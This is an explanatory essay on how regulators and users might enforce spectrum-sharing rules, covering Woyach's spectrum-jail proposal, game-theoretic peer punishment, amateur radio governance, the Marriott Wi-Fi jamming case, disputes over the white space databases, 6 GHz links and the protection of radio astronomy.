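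Some honest radios cause harm. A sensor may miss the incumbent, or a radio may take too long to stop after the incumbent starts. Woyach would punish harm regardless of intent, to give radios that cannot avoid interfering a reason to leave the band. The regulator must still decide how much harm to tolerate, and a stricter limit requires a longer sentence. If a distant cheat ruins only one in ten of the messages it transmits over, the regulator has a tenth as many chances to catch it as it would if every message were ruined, so the sentence must be ten times as long.

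### Operating tokens

Woyach would run the jail through the kind of database that already clears white space devices. The database would issue an operating token rather than a list of free channels. The token would let a radio look for a channel but wouldn't guarantee that one was free. If the radio caused harmful interference, the database would answer its next request with a jail token, and the radio would have to switch off until the sentence ended. The 6 GHz rules already let the FCC tell a database operator to exclude particular devices, which is much of what a jail token would do.

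An operating token can work even when the database is much slower than the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent transmits in 30% of slots at random, and the database issues permissions lasting M slots. If each permission must guarantee an empty channel, the database can offer only periods in which all M slots are idle. The chance of that is 0.7^M, or 17% for five slots and under 3% for ten. With ten-slot permissions, nearly all the idle time goes unused, even if the database can predict every transmission the incumbent makes. A radio with an operating token can use any idle slot it detects.

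The drawback is that a jail token takes effect only at the next request. A radio that starts interfering just after receiving a token can keep interfering until that token expires, so a slow database leaves the incumbent exposed longer. In a band like CBRS, where base stations must clear a channel within minutes of a radar appearing, tokens would have to be short or the database would need another way to interrupt a radio.

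A token that covers more bands or more time makes cheating more tempting, so the sentence must be longer. In Woyach's version, each token includes one slot that is guaranteed free of incumbents and serves as the home band. If cheaters are caught with probability 0.9, incumbents are active at least 10% of the time, and the home band has ordinary capacity, the sentence must exceed about 11 token periods when the token covers one other slot and about 24 when it covers 20 others.

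Radios might also use more bands than the regulator would like. When Woyach let them choose how many bands to use and adjusted the sentence to match, they kept adding bands until about a quarter of the spectrum was wasted on average. At a wrongful conviction rate of one in 10,000, they chose about 130 bands. Woyach suggests that a regulator who wants the spectrum well used should set a maximum number of bands.

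### Jail or a fine

Economists usually prefer fines to imprisonment because a fine transfers money, whereas prison destroys something of value. Woyach thinks this argument is weaker for radios. A jailed radio leaves its frequencies free for the incumbent or for a more honest newcomer, and the regulator doesn't have to pay for its upkeep. But jailing a radio does not compensate the incumbent for the harm, whereas a fine paid to the incumbent could.

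Woyach's main objection to fines is that nobody knows how large they should be. An engineer can estimate upper and lower limits for how much extra data a radio could send by cheating. Putting a monetary value on that data requires knowing what customers would pay, how the company sets its prices and what an edge over its competitors is worth. The regulator could set a very high fine to be safe, but innocent radios would sometimes have to pay it.

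A simple model in the thesis shows how much larger fines must be because of this uncertainty. The benefit of cheating varies from radio to radio according to a bell curve, and converting it to money adds a second, independent source of variation. If the two sources of variation are equally large, the average fine must be about 41% larger than the equivalent jail sentence to deter the same proportion of radios. If the variation from converting to money is three times as large as the other, the fine must be more than three times the jail sentence.

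Another problem is that a company may treat a fine as a price. Woyach borrows the example of parents who pick up their children late from day care and regard the fine as payment for an extra hour. Suppose cheating lets a network offer a faster service than it could honestly. A fine raises the cost of that service, but the company will keep cheating if customers will cover the cost, whereas jail makes the service itself worse.

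A second model captures this difference by comparing the quality of a service with the cost of providing it. A well-chosen fine and a well-chosen jail sentence burden honest providers equally if honest service can match the best quality available through cheating, but jail often burdens them less if cheating offers better quality. Fines are better for them mainly when honest service costs nearly as much as customers will pay, and that range shrinks as wrongful convictions become rarer.

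Uncertainty about prices widens the gap. If the regulator knows nothing about prices, the fine needed to guarantee deterrence is infinite, but jail can still work by removing all the extra quality that cheating provides. If honest providers bear 1% of the punishment that cheats do, their costs rise by about 1%. Woyach warns that the result relies on the strong assumption that the punishment grows in proportion to the quality gained by cheating.

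Jail also requires less identification than a fine. To collect a fine, the regulator must link a radio to a bank account through a secure, lasting identity. To impose a jail sentence, it only has to link the offence to a nearby radio for a limited time.

The case for jail is therefore strongest where the regulator wants to prevent interference however valuable the newcomer's service is. If the regulator would accept some interference from a valuable enough service, a fine would have the advantage of letting the newcomer pay to interfere. Woyach rules out accepting such interference because incumbents have priority under current law.

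### What must hold for jail to deter

Woyach describes rationality as a worst-case assumption, since some designers will build honest radios even when cheating would benefit them. But a jammer built to disrupt the incumbent is a worse case, because its designer may not care about losing service. Jail could still stop the jammer for the length of the sentence if its jail function worked, but the threat of jail would not deter the designer.

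Even among rational radios, some lose little by being jailed. A battery-powered sensor on a volcano may be able to wait a day to send its readings, and sitting in jail uses less energy than checking for an incumbent. Woyach proposes making jailed radios burn energy, for instance by keeping a phone's screen lit. If transmitting in the home band takes five times as much energy as in the shared band, and the two have equal capacity, a jailed radio must burn more energy in each slot than four transmissions in the shared band would use. A wrongly jailed sensor could run down its battery this way.

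A device that sends short, urgent messages at long intervals can cheat to get one through, then serve its sentence while it has nothing to send. Woyach leaves this problem unsolved, suggesting three remedies without modeling them. The regulator could start the sentence only when the device next has a message, combine several short sentences into a long one, or impose the sentence at a random later time.

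A jailed radio must also stop transmitting. If jailing relies on a direct command to stop, a cheating radio could escape by blocking the command. Tokens are safer because a radio has to stop when it fails to obtain a new one. With either method, the owner must not be able to disable the function by changing the software. Woyach leaves the design of that protection to future work, but the limiter that Peha proposed for adaptive radios could provide it.

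The promise to stay in the home band is harder to verify. When the difference between the two bands is only a software setting, a radio could claim to be at home while cheating in the shared band. Woyach's fallback is to make radios in the home band subject to jail as well. Deterrence then requires their wrongful conviction rate per slot to stay below

Ptx × Pcatch × β / (1 + β)

With a catch probability of 0.8, bands of equal capacity and an incumbent active 20% of the time, the limit is 8%, which leaves plenty of room for error. The limit falls to only 0.2% if the incumbent is active 0.5% of the time.

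Easily obtained new identities would undermine any sentence. In the simplified example, protecting an incumbent active 0.5% of the time required a sentence of 29 slots. Suppose a cheat can get a new identity and start transmitting again after 10 slots. It then averages 1.78 units per slot, while an honest radio that serves its wrongful sentences in full averages 1.47. A longer sentence would widen the gap, since only honest radios would serve the extra time. Woyach says a jail can tolerate identities that change periodically, but each identity must therefore last at least as long as the sentence, and the database must refuse to give a jailed radio a new one.

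The punishment also works only if the home band is worth keeping. If an unlicensed band becomes so crowded that a radio gets only a quarter of its former capacity, the sentence must rise from 11 slots to 44. Woyach proposes that the regulator either guarantee enough unlicensed spectrum or monitor congestion and adjust the sentence. Even then, the owner of a cheap transmitter built for a single use would have almost nothing to lose in any band.

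The hardest case involves many secondary users whose signals are harmful only in combination. In Woyach's small model, the incumbent can tolerate a fixed number of simultaneous transmitters, and the rest must queue. If the total is too high when a radio finishes transmitting, the regulator may jail that radio, even if another radio pushed the total over the limit. This can work if all the radios belong to one network with a common interest. Independent owners would need individual punishments, and the regulator would have to decide how to divide the blame.

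If more radios need to transmit than the incumbent can tolerate over the long run, the queue grows without limit and no punishment ensures that they follow the rules. Either they need more spectrum elsewhere, or someone, such as a database operator, must ration access before they transmit.

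## The case for punishment by the users themselves

Supporters of peer punishment would leave enforcement to the users, who notice interference first because their calls drop and their data arrive late. A database operator or a regulator with the power to jail radios is outside the band and has to be told what is happening in it. Users also know local facts missing from central records, such as which neighbour runs a faulty transmitter. They can respond within seconds, and nobody has to fund an enforcement agency. According to Bustamante, Park and colleagues in *Agent-Based Modelling Approach for Developing Enforcement Mechanisms in Spectrum Sharing Scenarios*, research on fisheries, forests and other shared resources suggests that central enforcement works well when the authority can afford to monitor people and very badly when it can't.

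People who expect to deal with one another again can punish cheats themselves, by refusing to deal with them in future, warning others or withdrawing privileges. Economists call this the "discipline of continuous dealing". This is the reply to Thomas Hobbes's objection, made in 1651, that people keep agreements only when a stronger power can punish them for breaking them.

### What Ostrom found

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that users had managed themselves, in some cases for centuries. In those that lasted, the people who monitored the resource were users or answered to the users. Sanctions were graduated, so a first or minor offence brought a small penalty and repeated or serious offences brought larger ones. A small first penalty shows the offender that someone is watching,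 and it does little damage if the accusation is wrong.

Monitoring can take almost no effort if the rules are well designed. When farmers take turns drawing water from a channel, the next farmer in line is already waiting and will object if the one before runs over time.

Bustamante and colleagues draw on this literature to say that self-government is easier when the resource changes slowly and users can monitor it constantly. It also helps if users talk face to face, belong to dense social networks, can exclude outsiders cheaply and accept being monitored. Radio meets few of these conditions. The state of a band can change from one second to the next, and keeping out everyone who owns a Wi-Fi or Bluetooth device would be very expensive.

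### The arithmetic of retaliation

Suppose two neighbouring networks can each limit their power or transmit at full strength. If both limit their power, each earns 3 units per round. If both transmit at full strength, each earns 1. A network that cheats while the other holds back earns 5, so cheating is more profitable in a single round.

Now suppose the networks will meet again, and each follows a rule that game theorists call the grim trigger: hold back until the other cheats, then transmit at full strength forever. A cheat gains 2 units today and loses 2 in every later round. Hoang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks*, give the general condition for such a threat to work:

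weight on the next round ≥ (cheating payoff − restraint payoff) / (cheating payoff − punishment payoff)

Restraint and cheating are worth the same here when the weight on the next round is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. This weight is the value today of one unit in the next round, and it can also represent the chance that there will be a next round. At 0.5, restraint is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which adds up to 6. Cheating is worth 5 now plus a total of 1 from all later rounds, also 6. A network therefore has a reason to hold back if it has a better than even chance of meeting its neighbour again, but not if it is about to leave.

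Engineers have designed many versions of this threat. Hoang and colleagues describe one in which users who share a base station all raise their power for a round after someone transmits too strongly. In another, users compare one another's data rates and jam the packets of anyone whose rate is out of line. Raising power hurts everyone on the band, whereas jamming can target only the cheat if the users have identified the right one.

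Cremene and Dumitrescu (2012), in *Emergence of Techno-social Norms in Cognitive Radio Environments*, doubt that retaliation suits unlicensed bands, because users there are anonymous, groups form and dissolve, and the same two radios may never interact again. They propose simulating how radios interact to find which behaviour serves everyone, then programming it into the radios as a norm.

One example shows both the appeal of this idea and its weakness. Two radios choose how many of 24 channels to occupy, and each extra channel that one takes reduces what both earn per channel. If both act selfishly, they take 7 channels each and earn 49 units each. With a norm of 5.25 channels each (the model allows fractions), they would each earn about 55. But a radio whose neighbour obeys the norm could take about 7.9 channels and earn 62, so an owner would gain by altering the software. Someone would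 have to prevent that, and certification already has the same problem with adaptive radios.

### What false accusations do to the threat

The grim trigger works only if users judge one another correctly. Signals fade and measurements contain noise, so an honest user will sometimes look like a cheat. Suppose this happens to each user in 5% of rounds. With two users, about 90% of rounds (0.95²) pass without a false accusation, so restraint lasts about 10 rounds on average before permanent punishment begins. With twenty users, only 36% of rounds (0.95²⁰) pass without one, and restraint lasts less than two rounds on average.

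Errors also weaken deterrence, as wrongful convictions do under a regulator. If the payoffs stay the same and users always notice real cheating, the condition becomes:

weight on the next round × chance of a round without false accusations ≥ 0.5

Two users now need to put a weight of about 0.55 on the future, slightly more than before. For twenty users, the left-hand side can never exceed 0.36, so permanent punishment fails to deter even users who value the future as much as the present. At this error rate, it works for at most 13 users. A spectrum jail also convicts innocent radios, but it punishes only the radio it convicts, while here a mistake about one user leads to punishment for all of them.

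The obvious remedy is for users to forgive, either by returning to restraint after a fixed number of rounds or by waiting for a second offence before retaliating, a strategy called tit for two tats. The table shows both approaches at the same 5% error rate, assuming nobody actually cheats.

| | Two users | Twenty users |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds until the first false accusation | 10 | 1.6 |
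| Share of time spent in punishment, if each punishment lasts three rounds | 23% | 66% |
| Average rounds until punishment, if it takes two accusations of the same user in a row | about 210 | about 22 |

Forgiveness makes cheating more rewarding. Even without errors, a two-round punishment deters only users who value the next round at least 0.62 times as much as the current one. A one-round punishment deters nobody who values the future less than the present, because the cheat gains 2 units now and loses 2 later. If users punish only after two offences in a row, a cheat can transmit at full strength every other round and earn an average of 4 units per round, compared with 3 for an honest user.

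Hoang and colleagues describe two other responses to error. A user following "contrition" accepts retaliation for interference it caused by accident and doesn't retaliate in turn. A user following "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats its last action if the payoff was high and switches if it was low. They still conclude that noise makes cooperation much harder to maintain.

### Losing a turn

Xiao and van der Schaar (2012), in *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Among Repeatedly Interacting Selfish Users With Imperfect Monitoring*, found a way to punish without wasting the band. Their secondary users take turns transmitting, one at a time. A local server measures the total interference and broadcasts a distress signal if it exceeds the incumbent's limit. The signal is sometimes wrong, and it doesn't identify who caused the excess.

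Each user keeps a score of how urgently every user needs a turn, and the user with the highest score transmits. Suppose it is A's turn and B transmits as well. The server detects too much power and sends the distress signal. The signal does not identify whether B or C was responsible, but both should have been silent. The users therefore update the scores in A's favour, and B and C can expect fewer turns. If there is no signal, A's score normally drops and the others rise.

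A false alarm changes the scores in the same way, so C may lose out through no fault of its own. But one user is always transmitting, so what C loses goes to A, whereas capacity is wasted when everyone retaliates at full power. Xiao and van der Schaar proved that, under certain conditions, turn-taking reaches an efficient outcome despite measurement errors, meaning that no user could do better without another doing worse. In their simulations, it also outperformed punish-and-forgive schemes at the error levels tested, even when those schemes used the best possible punishment length.

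The method works only if users interfere with one another strongly, because otherwise B could transmit during A's turn and still get good service. Users must also value future turns enough, and the model assumes a fixed set of users with synchronized clocks. Users carry out the punishment, but the method still needs a central authority. The incumbent or a regulator would run the server, which detects violations and sets each user's target share in advance.

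### A simulated weather-satellite band

Some researchers argue that users could manage with much less central control. *Spectrum anarchy: why self-governance of the radio spectrum works better than we think* (2020) considers self-governance as an alternative to private property rights, which a central authority still has to assign.

The agent-based study by Bustamante and colleagues compares central and distributed enforcement in the 1,695–1,710 MHz band, where phones share frequencies with stations that receive data from weather satellites. In an agent-based model, each simulated participant follows its own decision rule, and researchers observe what the whole group does. This model has one weather station, four base stations and 300 phones that move at random. Phones may never transmit in a zone next to the weather station, and only a limited number may transmit at once in a second zone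 around it.

Under central enforcement, the government fixes the size of the zones and the chance of detecting a violation. Under distributed enforcement, the weather station enlarges the zones after it detects interference and shrinks them when there is none. A larger zone is harder to watch, so the model sets:

detection rate = minimum safe zone size × equipment effectiveness / current zone size

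The phones' decision rule comes from research on tax evasion. A phone breaks the rules if it believes its chance of being caught is below:

1 / (1 + penalty × detection rate / (1 + discount rate)^delay)

With a penalty of 10, a detection rate of 50% and an immediate sanction, this threshold is 17%. If the sanction comes ten periods later and the phone discounts the future by 50% per period, the threshold rises to 92%, so a phone goes ahead even if it thinks it will probably be caught.

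The researchers ran 11,520 simulations. Central enforcement kept violations very low only when sanctions were immediate, the penalty was set to the maximum and the phones did not discount the future. Middling settings produced almost as many violations as the worst ones. Under distributed enforcement, the zones usually settled at a stable size. Starting with the smallest zones worked best, with no violations in almost a quarter of the time periods. The starting size mattered more than the quality of the detection equipment. Bustamante and colleagues interpret a small zone as a gesture of trust that the phones return.

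The model gives little support to that interpretation, because the phones follow the same decision rule under both systems and nothing in the rule represents trust. A smaller zone raises the detection rate by definition, and it also reduces the area where a transmission counts as a violation. Those two effects alone could explain the result.

It is also a weak test of peer punishment, because the party that responds to violations is an incumbent adjusting its own protection. The paper leaves enforcement among equals to future work. Its most relevant finding for that case is that phones broke the rules less often when they were notified that neighbours had been punished. Under central enforcement, this happened without any fall in total transmissions, but the effect was less clear under distributed enforcement.

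### Amateur radio

Amateur radio offers evidence from real users. Bustamante, Gomez and colleagues, in *Polycentric Governance in the US Amateur-Radio Community*, describe a hobby with close to 800,000 US licences. The FCC reserves bands for amateurs but doesn't assign them individual frequencies, so they must work out among themselves who transmits where. "Polycentric" means that authority is spread among several overlapping bodies, here the FCC, a national association and local clubs.

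Newcomers to amateur radio must pass an exam that volunteers administer. Nine of the 35 questions on the entry-level exam concern FCC rules and operating procedures. Amateurs then follow a code of etiquette and voluntary plans for which frequencies to use for which purposes. They can easily check on one another, because anyone can look up the licence behind a transmission in a public database. The community and the FCC's rules also generally forbid encryption, which would let someone hide commercial traffic.

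The response to a violation can escalate, much like Ostrom's graduated sanctions. Self-appointed "radio cops" correct other operators on the air, often because someone forgot to change a setting and is calling on the wrong frequency. A council in New England has a formal procedure for interference disputes, with a complaint, an investigation and a committee decision. If that fails, the council can go to the FCC. Volunteer monitors also report violations to the FCC under a formal agreement.

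Only the FCC can legally punish anyone, and amateur radio accounts for 0.1% of its enforcement actions. Amateurs may settle most disputes themselves, or the FCC may neglect them, since Bustamante and colleagues note that amateurs compete with wealthy commercial interests for its attention. The study does not measure how often amateurs break the rules, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

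Amateur radio operators also have advantages that most spectrum users lack. They have lasting identities and a shared hobby, and the ban on commercial use removes much of the profit from cheating. Citizens band radio, which required little more than registration, became notably congested in the 1970s. The paper mentions this only as a possible comparison, but it suggests that screening newcomers may matter as much as policing them.

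### Who pays for the punishing

Punishment takes effort, and its benefits go to everyone. Suppose each of nineteen neighbours loses 1 unit to a cheat, and stopping the cheat takes 5 units of effort. A neighbour who acts alone spends 5 units to save the group 19, but recovers only 1, so everyone would prefer that someone else did it. The first-order free-rider problem is overuse of the resource, and the second-order problem is that users leave the punishing to others. Punishing those who fail to punish also takes effort, so the same problem recurs. The neighbours could share the burden at about 0.26 units each, but then someone has to collect the contributions, and the group has begun to build a central authority.

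The grim trigger partly avoids this problem. Once a neighbour is transmitting at full strength, a network's best response is to do the same, so punishing requires no sacrifice. But both networks then earn 1 unit when they could earn 3, so both would gain by agreeing to start again. The threat of punishment therefore does little to deter a network that expects such a truce.

Users of a commons have found ways to punish each other with little extra effort, as a farmer can when he is already waiting by the irrigation channel. The volunteers who police amateur radio may enjoy the work or the standing it gives them. A commercial radio designed to get the best service for its owner has no such motive, so someone would have to program it to spend airtime on policing or pay its owner for the policing.

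### The Marriott case

Some users are eager to police a band because they profit from doing so. In March 2013 someone attended an event at the Gaylord Opryland, a Nashville hotel and convention centre managed by Marriott, and later complained to the FCC that the hotel was jamming personal Wi-Fi hotspots. Investigators found that staff had used a Wi-Fi monitoring system to disable guests' hotspots while the hotel charged exhibitors and other attendees $250 to $1,000 per device for its own Wi-Fi (FCC, 2014). In a settlement, Marriott agreed to pay $600,000, stop the unlawful blocking and file compliance reports every three months for three years.

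Marriott described the blocking as a form of policing. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Marriott settles complaint that it blocked guest Wi-Fi hotspots* (2014), the company said it was protecting guests from "rogue wireless hotspots" that could degrade service or enable cyber-attacks and identity theft. Marriott (2014) also pointed out that established IT companies sell the technology to help manage network reliability and security. A hotel may well need to deal with a hotspot set up to steal passwords, but according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *More Enforcement Action at the FCC*, the FCC concluded that the hotel could not block guests who posed no security threat.

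US law forbids jamming Wi-Fi, mobile phones and GPS, so users who punish a suspected cheat by jamming its packets, as some of the game-theory designs require, could be breaking the law. Legalizing such retaliation would require rules on who may use it and on what evidence. Without those rules, any company with the right equipment could call a competitor's signal a violation and jam it.

The penalty equalled the hotel's fees for 600 to 2,400 devices, which a large convention centre might collect over a small number of events. The guests could not have deterred the hotel by retaliating either, since a visitor with a phone has no practical way to shut down a hotel's network. They needed the FCC to act, and the settlement came about 19 months after the event that prompted the complaint.

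## The case incumbents make against new sharers

Marriott presented a commercial interest as a concern about interference, and newcomers to a band often accuse incumbents of doing the same. Incumbents answer that newcomers get the benefits of sharing while incumbents carry the risk. A television station earns nothing when an internet provider uses a vacant channel nearby, but it loses viewers if the provider transmits on the wrong channel.

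The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB, 2015) told the FCC that viewers who lose a channel to interference will watch another rather than complain, and that mobile customers whose calls drop will switch carriers. The incumbent then has to discover the interference itself and work out which device caused it. NAB argued that unlicensed users should bear this burden. If NAB is right about viewers, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that sharing is harmless.

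Incumbents also worry about transmitters that are harmless individually but may cause harmful interference together. Woyach modelled the combined interference from newcomers scattered at random around a receiver. Where newcomers are sparse, the nearest one contributes most of the total, so the incumbent has one main source to look for, but occasionally a newcomer is very close and causes extreme interference. In a dense city the total is more predictable, but it comes from so many devices that no single one is responsible. A fixed separation distance that covers both cases keeps rural newcomers much farther away than necessary. A database can avoid that waste if the registered positions are accurate.

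### False entries in the white space databases

In 2014 Bruce Franca, a former head of the FCC's engineering office who had moved to the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), began checking the public registration files for white space devices. The results appeared in NAB's *Emergency Motion for Suspension of Operations and Petition for Rulemaking* (2015). Franca found missing or false information in all nine required fields. At various points, more than a third of fixed devices had registered locations that were plainly wrong or highly doubtful. One was registered in the Atlantic, about 500 miles off Cameroon. Several dozen were registered at a single family home, and more than 20 at a water tower in Indiana, all listed as two metres above the ground.

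Contact names in the databases included "John Doe", and serial numbers included "Dan" and "test". The databases also did not match, although the rules required operators to synchronise their records at least daily. On one day in March 2015, two of them listed 558 fixed devices and a third listed 621.

These errors were possible because a "professional installer" could type in a fixed device's coordinates instead of having the device measure its own position. The FCC expected installers to be experienced and paid, but it set no formal qualifications. One manufacturer posted its installer's manual online, and anyone could order some of the devices directly. "You can become a professional installer by installing it," NAB's general counsel, Rick Kaplan, said in TV Tech's *NAB Petitions FCC to Shut Down White Space Database*.

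Some wrong locations were probably typing mistakes, but a user could also benefit from entering a false one. Most of Los Angeles had no vacant channels, so a user there could have registered the device in the countryside and received a long list of them. NAB did not identify anyone who had done this. It argued that the motive made no difference, because the database would list the wrong channels either way.

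It was unclear who was liable for false entries. The rules put the party responsible for a device in charge of keeping its entry accurate, but each registration named both an owner and a contact person, and the FCC acknowledged in 2016 that the rules did not settle which one was responsible. If both names were false, there was nobody to hold to account. Database operators such as Google were easy to find, and NAB wanted the FCC to impose consequences on them as well if they failed to correct false entries promptly. NAB also asked the FCC to suspend the databases until someone had verified the entries, require automatic location in every device, and postpone a pending proposal to loosen the white space rules.

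### Were they only test entries?

The Wireless Innovation Alliance, an industry group, replied that the suspicious records were test entries that did not correspond to actual radios. It added that no interference had occurred and no broadcaster had been harmed, according to Telecompetitor's *Wireless Stakeholders Defend Against Alleged TV White Spaces Database Flaws*.

Some of NAB's own examples support the alliance. At one point the contact listed for more than 80 devices was "Meld test", and Meld was a manufacturer. For dozens more it was "lin sun", the sample name in the software supplied with that type of device. But Microsoft, one of the companies best placed to know, said only that the entries "likely" were not errors. The alliance also said that most devices determined their location by GPS, but the FCC found in 2016 that most fixed devices in operation could not determine their location.

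Google argued that fictitious names and serial numbers had no operational significance. They did not affect the calculation that decides which channels a device may use, but NAB was concerned about what happens after interference, when an investigator needs someone to contact.

The FCC had database operators delete more than 60 registrations, over a tenth of the total, but this did not stop people from adding more bad entries. Two months after the petition, NAB found one device still registered in the middle of Lake Michigan and a new "John Doe" registered in a field on the Kansas–Oklahoma border.

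NAB therefore had strong evidence about the state of the records but weak evidence of harm. It conceded that widespread interference had not occurred and attributed this to the small number of devices, about 550 nationwide five years after the FCC finalised the rules. That explanation is plausible, but it weakens NAB's case for an emergency shutdown.

### The joint plan and the rules of 2019

Manufacturers at first objected to the cost of automatic location. They estimated $50 per device, plus at least $125,000 for each company to redesign its equipment. NAB replied that the per-device cost would fall to a few dollars at higher volumes, and that devices already sold for $1,000 to $5,000.

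The two sides settled in July 2015. Four manufacturers, accounting for more than 95% of the registered devices, joined NAB in proposing that every device should determine its own location or be controlled by one that did. TV Tech's *NAB and White Space Device Makers Agree on Geolocation* reported that existing stock would be exempt. Devices deep inside buildings, where GPS fails, could use a separate locator on a cable up to 100 metres long. A low-power device could instead take a reading just outside the building, provided the installer registered it within 30 minutes.

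In February 2016 the FCC proposed to adopt much of this plan and abolish the professional-installer option. It also proposed requiring databases to confirm the contact person's email address and telephone number before serving a device. It declined to add penalties for database operators, saying that existing rules already made them responsible for verifying, correcting and removing inaccurate data.

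The FCC then asked whether a wireless link could replace the cable. In its 2016 comments, the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) objected that someone could relay the signal and make a device appear to be tens of miles from its true position. TV Tech's *NAB Urges FCC to Act on White Space Geolocation* reported that by November NAB had told the FCC to adopt effective rules or end white space use.

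The FCC adopted the final rules in *Unlicensed White Space Devices* (2019), four years to the day after NAB filed its petition.

| Issue | What NAB wanted | Rule adopted in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Automatic in every device | Automatic in newly approved devices |
| Location checks | Daily | Daily |
| Separate locator for use indoors | Cable only | Cable or secure wireless link |
| Antenna height | Measured automatically | Installer may enter it by hand |
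| Email and telephone number | Database confirms them | No confirmation required |
| Responsibility for false entries | Database operators as well as device users | The party operating the device |

The FCC decided against confirming contact details because it would be expensive and could delay service. It noted that database operators had already begun rejecting clearly wrong information. The FCC let owners keep using older devices indefinitely because there were few such devices and it thought interference unlikely.

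NAB thus won on location, where errors are most likely to cause interference, and lost on the details an investigator would need afterwards. Its loss on antenna height probably matters little, because NAB's own comparison of 10 and 30 metres found the same channels available in 35 of 40 cities. Detroit was the main exception, with nine channels available at 10 metres and four at 30.

NAB also complained about errors in Nominet's database and petitioned the FCC to revoke Nominet's approval. The FCC refused in January 2022 because Nominet had already fixed the errors. Eggerton, in *FCC Denies NAB Petition to Revoke White Spaces Certification*, reported that the FCC thanked NAB for finding them. In both disputes, NAB identified a real fault but asked for a more drastic remedy than the fault required.

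### Microwave links at 6 GHz

Operators of microwave links can tolerate less downtime than a television station can. Engineers often design the links to work 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. If interference blocks a signal that a utility needs to isolate a damaged power line, fining or jailing whoever caused the interference a week later does not help the utility.

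The operators' sharpest dispute with the FCC concerned low-power indoor routers, which the agency allowed into the band in 2020 without requiring them to check a database. These routers have no registered location, and their owners are unlikely to know that a microwave link passes overhead. AT&T, electric utilities and a public-safety association, among others, challenged the decision in court. In *AT&T Services v. FCC* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's technical judgement that the risk of interference was insignificant. The court sent only one issue back to the agency, the broadcasters' request to reserve part of the band for mobile news crews.

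The court ruled on whether the FCC had reasoned adequately, which is a lower standard than proof that the routers are harmless. The operators had more success in January 2026, when the FCC put higher-power mobile devices under the central control they wanted.

### Telescopes that never transmit

Radio telescopes only receive signals, so a newcomer's sensor cannot detect them and the band appears empty even during an observation. *Can Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Protect Passive Radio Sciences?* (Hellbourg, 2026) examines whether any sharing scheme could protect radio astronomers and other passive users. The signals astronomers study are far weaker than ordinary transmissions, and some events, such as fast radio bursts, last milliseconds and cannot be observed again. A strong signal can also overload the receiver and corrupt a much wider range of frequencies than the transmitter used.

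Hellbourg calls this a weakest-link problem. If several transmitters must stay silent during an observation and their violations are independent, the chance of a clean observation is the product of each one's chance of complying. With 100 transmitters that each comply 99% of the time, only about 37% of observations are clean (0.99¹⁰⁰). For 99% of observations to be clean, each transmitter could break the rule only about once in 10,000 observations.

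The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that transmitters fail independently. If all 100 transmitters follow one database, and the only failures occur when the database wrongly clears all of them, which happens 1% of the time, then 99% of observations are clean. The weakest-link argument is therefore much stronger against free access than against central control, though a database cannot stop a transmitter that ignores it.

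Hellbourg's condition for compliance is the familiar one, that the expected penalty must exceed the gain from cheating, but it counts what the transmitter saves by not complying, such as the expense of moving to another band, as part of the gain. Anyone applying the condition must avoid counting the same lost traffic both as a gain from cheating and as a saving from not complying.

Incumbents could still suffer interference even if every new sharer followed the rules. Layers in the atmosphere sometimes trap radio waves and carry them hundreds of kilometres, well past the edge of a protected zone. The clocks and power supplies in monitoring equipment also give off radio noise. Hellbourg warns against relying on monitors at the telescope, where even faint emissions can swamp the signals from space.

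Hellbourg proposes dividing the spectrum into tiers. The most important scientific frequencies and the established radio quiet zones would keep permanent protection. Newcomers could use some neighbouring frequencies but would have to respect "just-in-time quiet zones", which restrict transmissions in a particular area and band during an important observation. Bands with little or no scientific use would be open to ordinary sharing.

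The paper does not estimate the gains, penalties or chances of being caught in any real band, so it shows what protection would require but not that existing schemes fall short. Hellbourg has also helped develop the signal watermarks that the paper recommends for identifying violators. The physical argument for permanent protection does not depend on those watermarks, and it is strongest for observations that nobody can repeat.

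### The price of an accusation

Sharing always harms an incumbent somewhat, even when newcomers behave well, so the incumbent has a reason to exaggerate the harm. Woyach analysed this incentive by letting the incumbent report interference to the spectrum jail. An incumbent that wants the band to itself can "cry wolf" by reporting messages as lost when they arrived. Enough false reports will send honest newcomers to jail so often that they retreat to their home bands.

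Woyach's remedy is to charge for every report, true or false, perhaps through a very short jail sentence for the accuser. If the charge is too high, incumbents will put up with real interference. If it is too low, lying pays. The model measures the incumbent's cost per delivered message. When the incumbent transmits only what it needs to, and reports every message that is really lost, this cost is:

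(1 + charge × share of messages reported lost) / share of messages delivered

An example with invented numbers shows how the charge works. The unit is the cost of sending one message. Suppose an honest newcomer raises the share of messages that fail from 1% to 10%, and the incumbent can drive it out by falsely reporting 20% of the messages that arrive.

| Charge per report | Cost per delivered message, truthful reports | Cost per delivered message, false reports added |
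|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| 1.0 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.43 |

Lying costs the incumbent less than truthful reporting when the charge for an accusation is 0.5, and more when it is 2. But if the jail convicts innocent radios so readily that false reports on 5% of delivered messages would drive the newcomer out, lying costs less at every charge. This agrees with Woyach's conclusion that charging for accusations works only if the wrongful conviction rate is low enough.

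An incumbent can also drive newcomers away by transmitting more than it needs to. Honest newcomers then find fewer gaps, and cheats collide with the incumbent more often and spend more time in jail. The extra transmissions could be gibberish, but Woyach points out that the incumbent could instead lease the time to a "band-sitter", a secondary user it trusts to give way. Woyach prefers this to false accusations because somebody gets useful service from the airtime. The regulator would set the charge for reports high enough that the incumbent would rather use a band-sitter. The thesis begins to work out that charge but leaves most of it to future research.

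A band-sitter would still let an incumbent choose its own competitors, or keep them all out. It would also complicate Woyach's use-it-or-lose-it rule, under which an incumbent loses its guarantee of protection if it transmits less than a minimum amount. An incumbent close to that minimum could count its tenant's traffic toward it. A radio telescope never transmits, so it could not meet the minimum, and a regulator would have to count its hours of observation instead.

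Woyach expects incumbents to have less incentive to lie as newcomers get better at avoiding them, because there would be less harm to complain about and less to gain from an empty band.

### When the newcomers become incumbents

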